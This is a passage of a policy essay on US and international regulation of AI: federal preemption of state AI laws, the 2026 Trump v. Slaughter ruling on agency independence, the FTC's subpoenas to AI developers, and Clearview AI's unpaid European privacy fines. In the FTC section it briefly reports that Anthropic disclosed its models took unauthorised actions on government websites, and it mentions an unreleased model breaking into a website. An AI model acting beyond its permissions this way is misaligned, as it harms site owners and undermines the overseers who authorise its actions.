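The letters to companies had more force because the people who signed them could also sue. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, announced in October that it would stop open-ended chats with under-18s. Bereaved parents had sued both companies by then, so these changes can't be credited to the attorneys general alone. In June 2026 a coalition of states went further and subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). Individual states also applied other kinds of pressure, as Delaware and California did over OpenAI's restructuring and California did over sexualised images from the chatbot Grok.

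### An executive order in place of a statute

After the administration failed twice in Congress, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order required the US attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to identify those laws, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports.

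An executive order instructs federal officials. It doesn't bind states, and it can't preempt their laws unless a statute gives the president that power. The order therefore worked indirectly, through lawsuits and money. Both have limits, because judges decide the lawsuits and federal agencies can attach conditions to a grant only if Congress has allowed them. The money at risk was what a state had left after paying for its broadband networks, so losing it would hurt the state without stopping construction.

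The first target was Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which required developers and users of AI in areas such as hiring and mortgages to guard against discrimination. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April 2026, and two weeks later the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case. The department based its argument on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection rather than on preemption, claiming that the act violated this guarantee by making companies prevent unintended differences between races and sexes while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity.

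No court decided whether they were right. Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against xAI while the company sought an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On 14 May, 35 days after xAI sued, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based mainly on notices to consumers. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new law dropped many of the safety and testing requirements.

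The lawsuits were probably not the main reason, since Polis had expressed doubts about the original act on the day he signed it, and legislators had already postponed it once because businesses found it unworkable. But the prospect of fighting the federal government must have strengthened those who wanted a retreat. The administration also had some success before bills became law. *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026) quotes a privacy lawyer who says that it helped to kill bills in Utah and Florida, both Republican states, where a call from the White House carries weight whatever the president's legal powers.

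Democratic states were harder to dissuade from regulating AI. New York's governor signed a law on the safety of frontier models about a week after the executive order, and Illinois legislators passed another in 2026. California kept a law that makes companies disclose what data they train models on. xAI asked a federal court to suspend that law, but the judge refused, and the company's appeal was pending in July, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

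In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, proposed a policy statement declaring that laws like Colorado's are "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) points out that Colorado had already repealed the version the FTC used as its example. The FTC's theory resembles the OCC's, but the OCC made binding regulations under a statute about national banks. A policy statement only explains how an agency reads the law, and Congress has passed no federal scheme for AI that state laws could conflict with. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

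### What the OCC had that the White House lacked

| | Mortgages | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who could override the states | The OCC, within its existing powers | Congress; the president only indirectly |
| Instrument | Two binding regulations | Executive order, lawsuits, grant conditions, draft policy statement |
| Time taken | Under a year from a bank's question to a national rule | No court ruling or statute a year after the order |
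| What replaced state law | A narrower federal standard and federal examiners | Nothing yet |
| Who could reverse it | The Supreme Court in 2009, Congress in 2010 | A later president can withdraw the order |

The attorneys general agreed in both cases, and more completely in 2004. They lost then because the OCC could preempt state law itself unless Congress acted to stop it. In 2025, by contrast, their opponents needed a majority in both houses, so the states could win by persuading enough senators to leave the law unchanged. A similar advantage had helped the EU's data protection authorities keep the public register of AI systems.

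Colorado shows that this protection is incomplete. A state can abandon a law because it fears the expense of defending it, and then nobody learns whether the federal objection was sound. But the states that gave way also had their own doubts, and an elected legislature is entitled to change its mind.

### Congress after the midterm elections

The serious attempt at a federal statute began in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner, according to the Institute for Law & AI. In July the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, covering only catastrophic risks from the most powerful models.

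Under the proposal described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), states could impose no new duties on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. This limit was aimed at the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. States would keep their general laws, their rules for people who deploy or use AI, and their protections for children. In exchange, attorneys general who opted in would receive the companies' reports and could enforce the main federal duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

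An attorney general would thus lose a state law but gain a federal one to enforce. The 26 attorneys general who wrote in September wanted a federal law to enforce while keeping their state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved eleven AI bills by then, but the full House had not voted on any of them.

Democrats won both houses in November. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) gives them 256 seats to 169 in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate, with some races still undecided. From January they can block any preemption bill, so the state laws will stay in force unless the parties agree on one. But Democrats can't easily pass a law that protects the states, because most Senate bills need 60 votes and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses.

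The election has already affected the terms. The July bill had set a ceiling in its three areas. On 19 November Trahan published a revised summary that calls for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would set a minimum and states could keep more protective laws.

### The argument for one national rule

A frontier developer trains a model once and sells it in every state. If California requires changes to how the company trains it, people in Texas get the changed model too, though they have no vote in California. A state can regulate a factory or a hospital within its borders without affecting its neighbours, but it can't easily do that with a model's training. The strictest large state may therefore end up setting policy for the country, even though Congress is the only legislature that answers to everyone affected.

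The federal government can also do more than the states, because it has intelligence about foreign attacks and can negotiate with other countries. Under the July bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, provisionally for 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. No state has a power as strong. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. A statute would thus protect developers as well as the public. The Institute for Law & AI argues that federal officials have been restricting models without due process for the company, under older powers that Congress never designed for the purpose.

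Uniformity has value even when every state rule is sensible. Three states might require incident reports with different deadlines, forms, and definitions of an incident. A developer's engineers would then spend the first days of an emergency on paperwork that makes nobody safer. This burden usually falls hardest on small companies, but that matters less here because the frontier safety laws apply mainly to very large developers that can afford lawyers.

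These are good reasons for a strong federal law that replaces state ones, but not for the 2025 moratorium, which would have removed the state laws without replacing them. The mortgage case shows that a federal replacement also carries risk. The OCC supplied one and was confident in its examiners, but once states could no longer act against national banks, nobody else was left to notice if the replacement was too weak. Congress took six years to correct that. A three-year limit like the one in the June draft would help, because Congress would have to renew the preemption and could first review the federal regulator's performance.

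Floor preemption avoids the danger of a weak national rule but gives up most of the uniformity, because a developer would still have to follow every stricter state law. Someone would also have to decide which laws are stricter. One state might demand a short report within a day and another a full investigation within a month, and it isn't obvious which protects people more. Who would make that decision was one of the questions still open at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

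## Four US agencies that pledged to police AI, and the president's power to remove their heads

A federal law that replaced state rules on AI would depend on federal agencies to enforce it, so it matters whether they can act without the president's approval. In April 2023, four federal agencies promised to enforce existing law against harmful uses of AI: the FTC; the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees lenders and other financial companies; the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which deals with discrimination at work; and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division.

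*Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, written by Chopra, Clarke and colleagues on behalf of the four agencies, states that existing law applied to automated systems just as it did to other practices. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, was blunter in the agency's announcement (FTC, 2023): "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books."

Unlike Canada's privacy commissioners, the four agencies did not have to ask anyone for new powers.

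| Agency | Main powers over AI | Could the president dismiss its head at will in 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| FTC | Make rules and bring cases against unfair or deceptive business practices | No, only for stated causes |
| CFPB | Make rules for financial companies, inspect them and fine them | Yes, since a 2020 court ruling |
| EEOC | Investigate and sue private employers | Unclear: members had five-year terms, but the law listed no causes for dismissal |
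| Civil Rights Division | Sue over discrimination in housing, lending, voting and other areas | Yes |

The CFPB had already told lenders that the law requires them to give specific reasons for refusing someone credit, and that using a model too complicated to explain was no defence. The FTC had made companies destroy algorithms trained on data they should not have collected.

The joint statement had no legal force, as a note at the end made explicit. Future agency heads could drop the pledge without repealing anything.

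### The cases that followed

The FTC brought the best-known cases. In December 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The FTC alleged that the system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in black and Asian neighbourhoods. In September 2024 it announced five cases over deceptive uses of AI. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" and agreed to pay $193,000.

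In 2023 the EEOC settled with iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, for $365,000 after alleging that the company's software automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. In 2024 the EEOC supported a job applicant suing Workday, whose software screens applications for many employers. The Civil Rights Division backed tenants in a lawsuit against SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants, and SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million in 2024. The CFPB relied more on guidance and rules, including a joint rule with other regulators on software that values homes.

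The agencies would probably have brought most of these cases without the joint statement. The EEOC sued iTutorGroup a year before the statement. The cases also concerned particular products, not the training of general-purpose models. The FTC opened an investigation into OpenAI in 2023, but it had not led to a case by the time Khan left office.

### What changed in 2025

All four agencies changed direction soon after President Trump returned to office in January 2025. That month he dismissed two of the EEOC's three Democratic members, leaving it with too few members to make major decisions until October. The EEOC also removed its AI guidance from its website. On 1 February Trump dismissed Rohit Chopra, the head of the CFPB, and in May the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, including the one on credit decisions by complex algorithms. In March Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats,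 Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

Withdrawing guidance doesn't repeal the law behind it. A lender still has to explain why it refused someone credit, because Congress imposed that duty by statute. But the lender has less to fear if the agency is unlikely to check.

The policy change on disparate impact went further. Disparate impact means that a rule or practice has unequal effects on different groups, whether or not anyone intended them. Suppose an employer's software accepts 60 of 100 men who apply and 42 of 100 women. The women's rate is 70% of the men's, below the 80% that federal agencies have used since 1978 as a rough threshold for concern. The employer must then show that the software tests something the job requires. Even if the employer shows this, the applicants can win by identifying a fairer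 method that works as well.

Disparate impact matters for AI because software can disadvantage a group even when nobody meant it to, and intent is hard to prove. The iTutorGroup case was unusual because the alleged age limits were explicit. In April 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. That September the EEOC began closing its pending complaints of this kind, and in December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money.

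The administration argued that the disparate impact doctrine pushes employers to balance their workforce by race to avoid lawsuits, and so conflicts with treating people as individuals. Judges and scholars had raised this objection long before AI became an issue, and a new government is entitled to act on it. But Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991, and an executive order can't remove it.

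Workers can therefore still sue. In May 2025 a judge let the case against Workday proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over. However, most rejected applicants know only that they were rejected. The EEOC can demand an employer's records on everyone who applied, which is how somebody would discover the 60 and the 42.

The agencies also lost staff. The CFPB tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its 1,700 employees in April 2025, but a judge blocked the plan. In July Congress nearly halved the maximum funding the bureau could draw. NPR reported that about 70% of the Civil Rights Division's lawyers had left or were leaving by the end of May.

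### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Trump v. Slaughter*

Slaughter sued, relying on a 1935 precedent about her own agency, the FTC. The US Constitution gives executive power to the president but does not directly address dismissing officials. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that a president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the FTC, because he wanted someone more sympathetic to his programme. Humphrey died before the Court ruled, so the 1935 case is known as *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

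Humphrey's side won unanimously. The judges reasoned that the FTC mainly filled in the details of laws and judged cases under them, so its members did not exercise the president's power and Congress could limit the grounds for dismissing them. Congress later created dozens of similar agencies, with several members, fixed terms and removal protection.

In *Seila Law* (2020), the Court narrowed the exception by refusing to extend it to an agency with a single head, and struck down the CFPB director's protection from removal. This is why Trump could lawfully dismiss Chopra in 2025 while Slaughter's dismissal was still in dispute.

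On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies internally and sues in federal court, all of which are executive powers. He concluded that its members must therefore answer to the president, who can dismiss them at will.

The ruling directly concerned only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar agencies at will. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Roberts named the Federal Reserve and certain courts as possible exceptions, but not agencies like the EEOC. On the same day, the Court let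 Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, stay in office while her case continued. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the Cook ruling as narrow and based on the administration's failure to let her argue her case.

Roberts also contrasted the power to sue with powers to investigate and inform, which may merely assist Congress. So Congress may still be able to protect the head of a body from removal if the body only investigates and reports, but probably not if it also writes rules or sues companies. If so, a federal watchdog could seldom have both removal protection and binding power. The ruling doesn't affect state attorneys general, who hold their powers under state law.

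### The FTC's investigation of AI developers

The FTC remained active after the president gained the power to dismiss its members. On 30 September 2026, it confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over potential risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. It had opened the inquiry that summer. Capelouto and Gold (2026) report in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the agency was also investigating METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

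On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long. It asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas the next day, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

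On 26 October, the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC sent similar demands to people at other AI companies but did not name them. Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

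The FTC has no AI safety law to enforce, so it has to treat these incidents as consumer protection problems. A company deceives customers if it advertises safeguards that don't work, which is presumably why the FTC wanted marketing materials as well as incident reports. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. It is less obvious how either test applies when an unreleased model breaks into a website, since the site's owner may never have bought anything from the developer.

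The FTC also can't enforce its own subpoenas. If a company refuses to comply, the agency has to ask a court to compel it. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can obtain an order that lasts up to 20 years and seek penalties for each violation of it. Still, two leading frontier developers had to search their records and prepare to explain themselves, which few of the advisory bodies in Britain or Canada could have made them do.

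### What independence would add

An agency under the president's control can evidently press AI developers hard. Independence might still help an agency's policies outlast a change of president, but removal protection would have done less at the FTC than it seems. The president could already choose the chair, and Khan's resignation gave Trump a seat to fill. Once the Senate confirmed his choice, Republicans would have had a three-to-two majority without anyone being dismissed.

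In December 2025, the FTC cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Two Republican commissioners had opposed the case from the start, so a Republican majority would probably have cancelled the order even if Slaughter and Bedoya had stayed. But Slaughter and Bedoya could have read the file and published a dissent. By June 2026, the FTC had only two members, both Republicans.

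The EEOC's dismissals made more difference. Democrats had a three-to-one majority in January 2025 and could have kept it until mid-2026, when one Democrat's term was due to end. They might have kept the AI guidance and continued to pursue disparate-impact complaints for another year and a half. This would have delayed the new president's policy but not permanently blocked it. Supporters of independence would see the delay as stability, though someone who had voted for the new president might consider it obstruction.

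Independence also lets an agency act against the president's wishes, but the FTC's investigation is a weak test of that. A better test would be an investigation that the president wanted to stop. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. His view that companies shouldn't release unsafe systems matches what other administration officials have said, according to Curi. The president's order of December 2025 had also asked for the FTC's proposed statement against state AI laws. According to Gold (2026), *FTC advancing on its AI safety probe*, it was still unclear how deep the inquiry would go, because of the administration's generally light touch.

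A president can also use an agency against companies he dislikes. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling in *Slaughter*, warned that a business out of favour with the White House could face one agency after another. Anthropic had told investors to expect disproportionate scrutiny from the government, and Curi thought the demands for testimony appeared to confirm this.

The evidence for that is mixed. OpenAI received a subpoena too, and Anthropic had disclosed that its models took unauthorised actions on government websites, which would interest any regulator. But an independent commission could have made the same demands and raised less suspicion about its motives. The FTC may also have had good reasons to investigate METR, but an outside evaluator that expects questions from the president's appointees may become more careful about whom it criticises.

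Presidential control also makes agreement between federal agencies weaker evidence. President Biden had chosen all four heads who signed the 2023 statement, so they never represented four independent opinions. If one president can now dismiss nearly all such officials, they are more likely to make the same errors. State attorneys general are a better check on federal judgment. On the day the FTC sent its subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users about its chatbot's safety.

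### The case for elected control

Roberts's main argument was that voters can't tell who is responsible for a bad decision when power is spread among officials whom nobody can dismiss. If the president controls those officials, voters "know whom to blame—and whom to fire". Biden's appointees had changed policy on AI without a new statute, and on this view Trump's appointees had just as much right to change it back.

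Gorsuch added that independent agencies had never been the neutral expert bodies their supporters imagined. Humphrey seems to have got his job through Republican Party loyalty, and he had close links to the timber industry, which the FTC had investigated. The majority also thought that officials who escape the president's control often become more dependent on Congress. These are strong arguments against the view that removal protection takes politics out of regulation.

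They are weaker against the dissent by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who defended a compromise between expertise and political control. Presidents already chose the members and the chair, and could dismiss them for neglect or misconduct. A presidential election is also a blunt way to hold the FTC to account, because people vote once every four years on the economy, immigration and many other issues, and few will change their vote over one subpoena or one abandoned case. FedManager's *Supreme Court Narrows 90-Year-Old Limits on Presidential Removal Power* quotes Slaughter's complaint that presidents could now replace watchdogs with "lapdogs".

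Control by an elected president is a good basis for setting broad policy, such as whether to pursue disparate-impact cases at all, but a worse one for deciding whether a particular company broke the law, because the president may have reasons to favour or punish that company. Courts provide some protection against unfair punishment, but they can do much less when an agency never brings a case.

Congress still has some ways to restrain a president. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members before an agency can act, or more than a bare majority for its decisions. On a commission with three Republicans and two Democrats, a four-vote rule would require the Republicans to win over at least one Democrat. But the president could dismiss a Democrat who refused, so the rule would work only if the Senate declined to confirm a more compliant replacement. The agency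 might then be unable to act against anyone, including an AI developer that had plainly broken the law. Congress could also take powers from the agencies, but Gorsuch expected presidents to veto such bills.

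## Clearview AI: regulators agreed and the fines went unpaid

The FTC can ask an American court to enforce its orders against an American company, but a Greek or Italian privacy regulator can't easily do the same. Clearview AI, a New York company, sells a search engine for faces. Between 2021 and 2024, regulators in Canada, Australia and six European countries found that it had broken their privacy laws. Four of the European regulators, all in the EU, fined it a total of €95.7 million. Clearview ignored the fines, according to noyb, an Austrian group that campaigns for privacy.

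Clearview copies photographs of faces from public websites, including social media. Its software turns each face into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the face's shape. A customer, usually a police force, uploads a photograph and gets back the pictures with the most similar vectors and links to the pages they came from. These links can reveal a person's name, relationships, politics and religion (Hamilton, 2026, *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*). Clearview claimed to hold more than three billion images in 2021 and more than 60 billion by October 2025.

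### Why regulators found it unlawful

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a company use personal data only on certain legal grounds, such as consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. Britain kept its own version of the law after leaving the EU. A company that uses biometric data to identify people needs a stronger justification, for example that those people have "manifestly made public" the data themselves. Clearview asked nobody for consent, so it needed another justification.

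In May 2021, the British charity Privacy International and its partners complained about Clearview to five European authorities. According to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*, they argued that none of the other legal grounds for processing the data applied. Someone who posts a wedding photograph has not published a measurement of their face, and the guests may not know that the picture is online. All five authorities found Clearview's practices unlawful.

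These five findings probably amount to only one or two independent opinions, because the authorities applied almost the same law to similar complaints. The Canadian and Australian findings add more because they rest on different statutes. Clearview doesn't deny that it collects images of faces without asking, so any mistakes the regulators made would mostly be about the law.

The table lists the eight countries' decisions. For EU countries other than Italy, the last column relies on noyb.

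| Country | Date | Main finding | Order | Fine | Paid or obeyed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | February 2021; orders by three provinces in December | No consent or reasonable purpose | Don't sell there; make best efforts to stop collecting and to delete | None | Had already stopped selling; fought the orders in court |
| Australia | October 2021 | Collected sensitive data unfairly and without consent | Stop collecting; delete within 90 days | None | Dropped its appeal in 2023; regulator stopped pursuing it in 2024 |
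| France | December 2021; fined October 2022 | No legal basis | Stop; delete within two months | €20m, then €5.2m more | Ignored |
| Italy | February 2022 | No legal basis | Stop and delete | €20m | Unpaid, and data still held, in 2025 |
| UK | May 2022 | Several breaches of data protection law | Stop and delete | £7.55m | Still in the courts |
| Greece | July 2022 | No legal basis | Stop and delete | €20m | Ignored |
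| Austria | May 2023 | No legal basis | Delete the complainant's data; appoint an EU representative | None | Ignored |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | Illegal database | Stop, or pay up to €5.1m more | €30.5m | Ignored |

### Clearview's arguments

Clearview's arguments are stronger than the size of the fines suggests. The GDPR covers a company outside the EU only if it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour. Clearview says it has no EU customers and only matches pictures, without monitoring anyone's behaviour. If copying a photograph were enough to bring a company under the law of the country where the person pictured lives, a search engine would have to follow the privacy laws of every country whose residents appear in its image results.

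Clearview also argues that its customers are foreign police and security agencies. Under the principle of comity, one state does not normally regulate how another enforces its criminal law. If a British regulator could make Clearview delete its pictures of British people, American detectives could no longer use those pictures in their investigations.

In Canada, Clearview argued that it did not need consent because the photographs were publicly available. British Columbia's law has an exception for public information, but the regulations describe it as covering publications such as magazines, books and newspapers, and the courts agreed with the commissioner that social media did not qualify. In Alberta, a judge ruled in May 2025 that parts of the province's law were unconstitutional because the consent rules restricted freedom of expression too broadly, but he let the order against Clearview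 stand, according to infonews.ca's *Alberta's personal information protection law ruled partly unconstitutional* and Mondaq's *Clearview AI v Alberta*.

A more practical objection is that a photograph rarely shows where its subject lives, so Clearview can't easily find and delete everyone from British Columbia. But Clearview had already attempted something similar for Illinois. In 2020 it told a court there that it would skip pictures whose metadata placed them in the state, and would also skip web addresses containing words such as "Chicago". When the commissioner asked why it couldn't do this for British Columbia, Clearview said it couldn't but gave no reason. Such filters would miss many people, but the order required only "best efforts".

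British Columbia's Court of Appeal upheld the order in February 2026. Iyer (2026), in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*, reasoned that Clearview still had a real connection to the province after it stopped selling there, because it kept collecting images of residents' faces. In April, Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear the case.

Clearview's database also does some good. The American trial judge in the case before Hamilton noted that it has helped to solve crimes and exonerate innocent people. A legislature could decide that these benefits justify the intrusion and pass a law permitting it under supervision. Privacy regulators have much less freedom to make that choice because they must apply existing law.

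### Why the fines are hard to collect

Clearview has no offices or staff in the EU, and apparently no assets there either, so a French regulator can't collect a fine by asking a local court to take money from the company's bank account. The regulator would need the help of an American court, and American courts have traditionally refused to enforce other countries' penalties. Most states have statutes on recognising foreign money judgments, but most of these statutes, including New York's, exclude fines. A European who won damages from Clearview might have a better chance of collecting than a regulator that fined it.

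After Clearview ignored the December 2021 order, the French authority fined it €20 million in October 2022 and threatened a further €100,000 for every day of delay after a two-month deadline. In May 2023 it demanded €5.2 million for 52 days of delay. Daily penalties work well on a company that expects to pay eventually, but if the authority can't collect them, a longer delay costs the company nothing extra.

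Clearview may also have been unable to pay. The retired judge who mediated its American settlement talks attested that it could not pay even a judgment of tens of millions of dollars. Its estimated value in January 2024 was $225 million, and the EU fines come to nearly half of that. If the authorities had been able to enforce the fines in New York, they might have bankrupted the company and collected only part of the money.

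In April 2025, three years after Italy's data protection authority fined Clearview, Guido Scorza, a member of the authority, said he had been working with American authorities to notify the company of the fine, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI faces more legal uncertainty in UK and US*. Formal notice makes it harder for Clearview to claim that it didn't know, but it doesn't oblige an American court to collect the fine.

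When the Dutch authority announced its fine in September 2024, its chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, said it would investigate whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable for the violations. This threat is more serious than another corporate fine because the company can do without Europe more easily than its directors, who may want to travel or own property there. But in October 2025, noyb still thought that European authorities had found no way to enforce their decisions.

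On 28 October 2025 noyb asked Austrian prosecutors to bring a criminal case against Clearview and its managers. The GDPR lets member states make some violations a crime, and Austria has done so, with a maximum sentence of one year in prison. Prosecutors can use procedures that work across the EU, so a conviction could make it risky for an executive to visit any member state. But the complaint is only a request to prosecute, and executives who stay in the United States are probably safe, because extradition normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries.

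### The British appeals

Clearview went to court over the British decision but not the EU ones. The ICO had announced a provisional fine of just over £17 million in November 2021, then reduced it to £7,552,800 in its final decision of May 2022. It also ordered Clearview to stop collecting British residents' data and delete what it had.

In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against regulators' decisions, cancelled both the fine and the order. According to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, the First-tier Tribunal found that Clearview's activities were within the law's territorial scope but outside its subject matter. It accepted Clearview's argument that data protection law did not cover a service for foreign police and security agencies.

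The ICO appealed, and the Upper Tribunal reversed the decision in October 2025. Williams, Church and Butler (2025), in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)*, interpreted the exemption as covering only activities that EU states had kept under their own control, such as national security. A private company doesn't acquire the exemption by selling to a government. The three judges also held that a machine can monitor behaviour by collecting and sorting data for later use, even if no person is watching. Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) describes their comparison with a CCTV camera, which they thought monitors people as soon as it starts recording.

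Clearview got permission to appeal on 19 December 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, lists the three questions before it:

- Does Clearview itself monitor the behaviour of people in Britain?
- If it doesn't, is its work closely enough related to monitoring by its customers?
- If only its customers do the monitoring, does the law exempt Clearview because those customers are foreign states?

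Privacy International, which supported the ICO in the case, thinks Clearview must lose if the answer to the first question is yes, because Clearview claims no immunity for its own activities. Clearview told the court that it does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). The court had not ruled by early December.

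A win for the ICO would not end the case. So far the tribunals have decided only whether the ICO had the power to act, and the Upper Tribunal sent the question of whether the fine and order were justified back to the First-tier Tribunal. Four and a half years after the fine, the ICO has yet to win on that question. If it did, it would face the same difficulty collecting the fine as the French and Italian regulators.

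Still, the appeals are some evidence that such orders matter to Clearview. If it were certain that nobody could enforce them, it would have little reason to pay lawyers to fight them in Britain and three Canadian provinces. Clearview may fear that the rulings will put off investors or customers, or that another country's courts will follow them.

### What changed Clearview's conduct

Clearview left Canada in July 2020, while four Canadian privacy commissioners were investigating it together. This was a success for the commissioners, who had not yet ordered anything. But Clearview lost only its Canadian customers, and it continued to collect images of Canadians' faces for police elsewhere to search.

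Clearview gave up more in Illinois. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get written consent before collecting biometric data, and people can sue over violations without waiting for a regulator. The act sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. If 225,000 people, fewer than 2% of the state's residents, each claimed $1,000, the total would equal Clearview's estimated value in 2024.

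In May 2020, facing a lawsuit under the act and a request for an injunction, Clearview said it would cancel the accounts of all its private customers and of every customer in Illinois. Two years later it settled a case brought by the American Civil Liberties Union. The settlement permanently barred it from giving private parties access to the database unless it complied with the Illinois act, and required it to let Illinois residents opt out. Its American customers are now government agencies and their contractors.

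New privacy laws in other states also had some effect. According to Hamilton, Clearview extended its opt-out programme to more states, or stopped doing business there, when the laws required it, including in California and Virginia. The company complied without a long fight because the laws were binding and American courts could enforce them. An opt-out is still much weaker than the consent that European law usually requires, because most people in the database have probably never heard of Clearview.

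American law was less successful at getting money from Clearview. A separate settlement would have given the people in the United States whose faces were in its database the equivalent of a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million on the 2024 estimate. Their payout would have been larger if the company had grown. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected that the victims might get nothing and that the deal did not require Clearview to change its conduct.

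A federal appeals court cancelled the settlement in July 2026 because nobody had separately represented the group due the smallest payout in the negotiations. Members of that group would have received one share each, while Illinois residents would have received ten each and residents of California, New York and Virginia five each. The judges did not object to the lack of limits on Clearview's business. They thought the company was unlikely to give up its business model in a settlement, and that a trial might have used up its money before it paid anyone.

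Clearview therefore changed whom it sold to much more than how it operated. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) reports that by 2026 the US Bureau of Indian Affairs was using Clearview and wanted six accounts to look for missing people. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a tool Clearview was developing that could extend a face search into automated research on the person's background and associates.

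### What European regulators could reach

European regulators had more control over Clearview's potential customers than over Clearview itself. In February 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, for using Clearview unlawfully. The Dutch authority warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could expect fines for using it. Such fines are easy to collect and may have done more to keep Clearview out of Europe than the €95.7 million in fines against the company. They protect Europeans from searches by their own police but not by American police.

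The regulators had binding powers and broadly agreed with one another, so their difficulty was mainly with Clearview's position. Reddit, another American company, has an office in London and sells advertising in Britain. It recently withdrew its appeal against an ICO fine of £14.47 million over children's data and must now pay in full (Wraight, 2026, *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*).

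Like Reddit, the largest American AI developers have offices and paying customers in Europe that they would not want to lose. A small developer that trained its model on Europeans' data but sold it only in the United States would be more like Clearview, and European regulators could probably do little more than fine it and act against its directors if they travelled to Europe.

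## Grok's sexualised images and regulators able to cut off a market

Unlike Clearview, Elon Musk's company xAI had a lot to lose in Europe. It owned X, formerly Twitter, which has European offices and millions of European users. It had also built its chatbot Grok into the site. Anyone could reply to a stranger's photograph and tell Grok to alter it, and the altered picture would appear publicly beneath the original.

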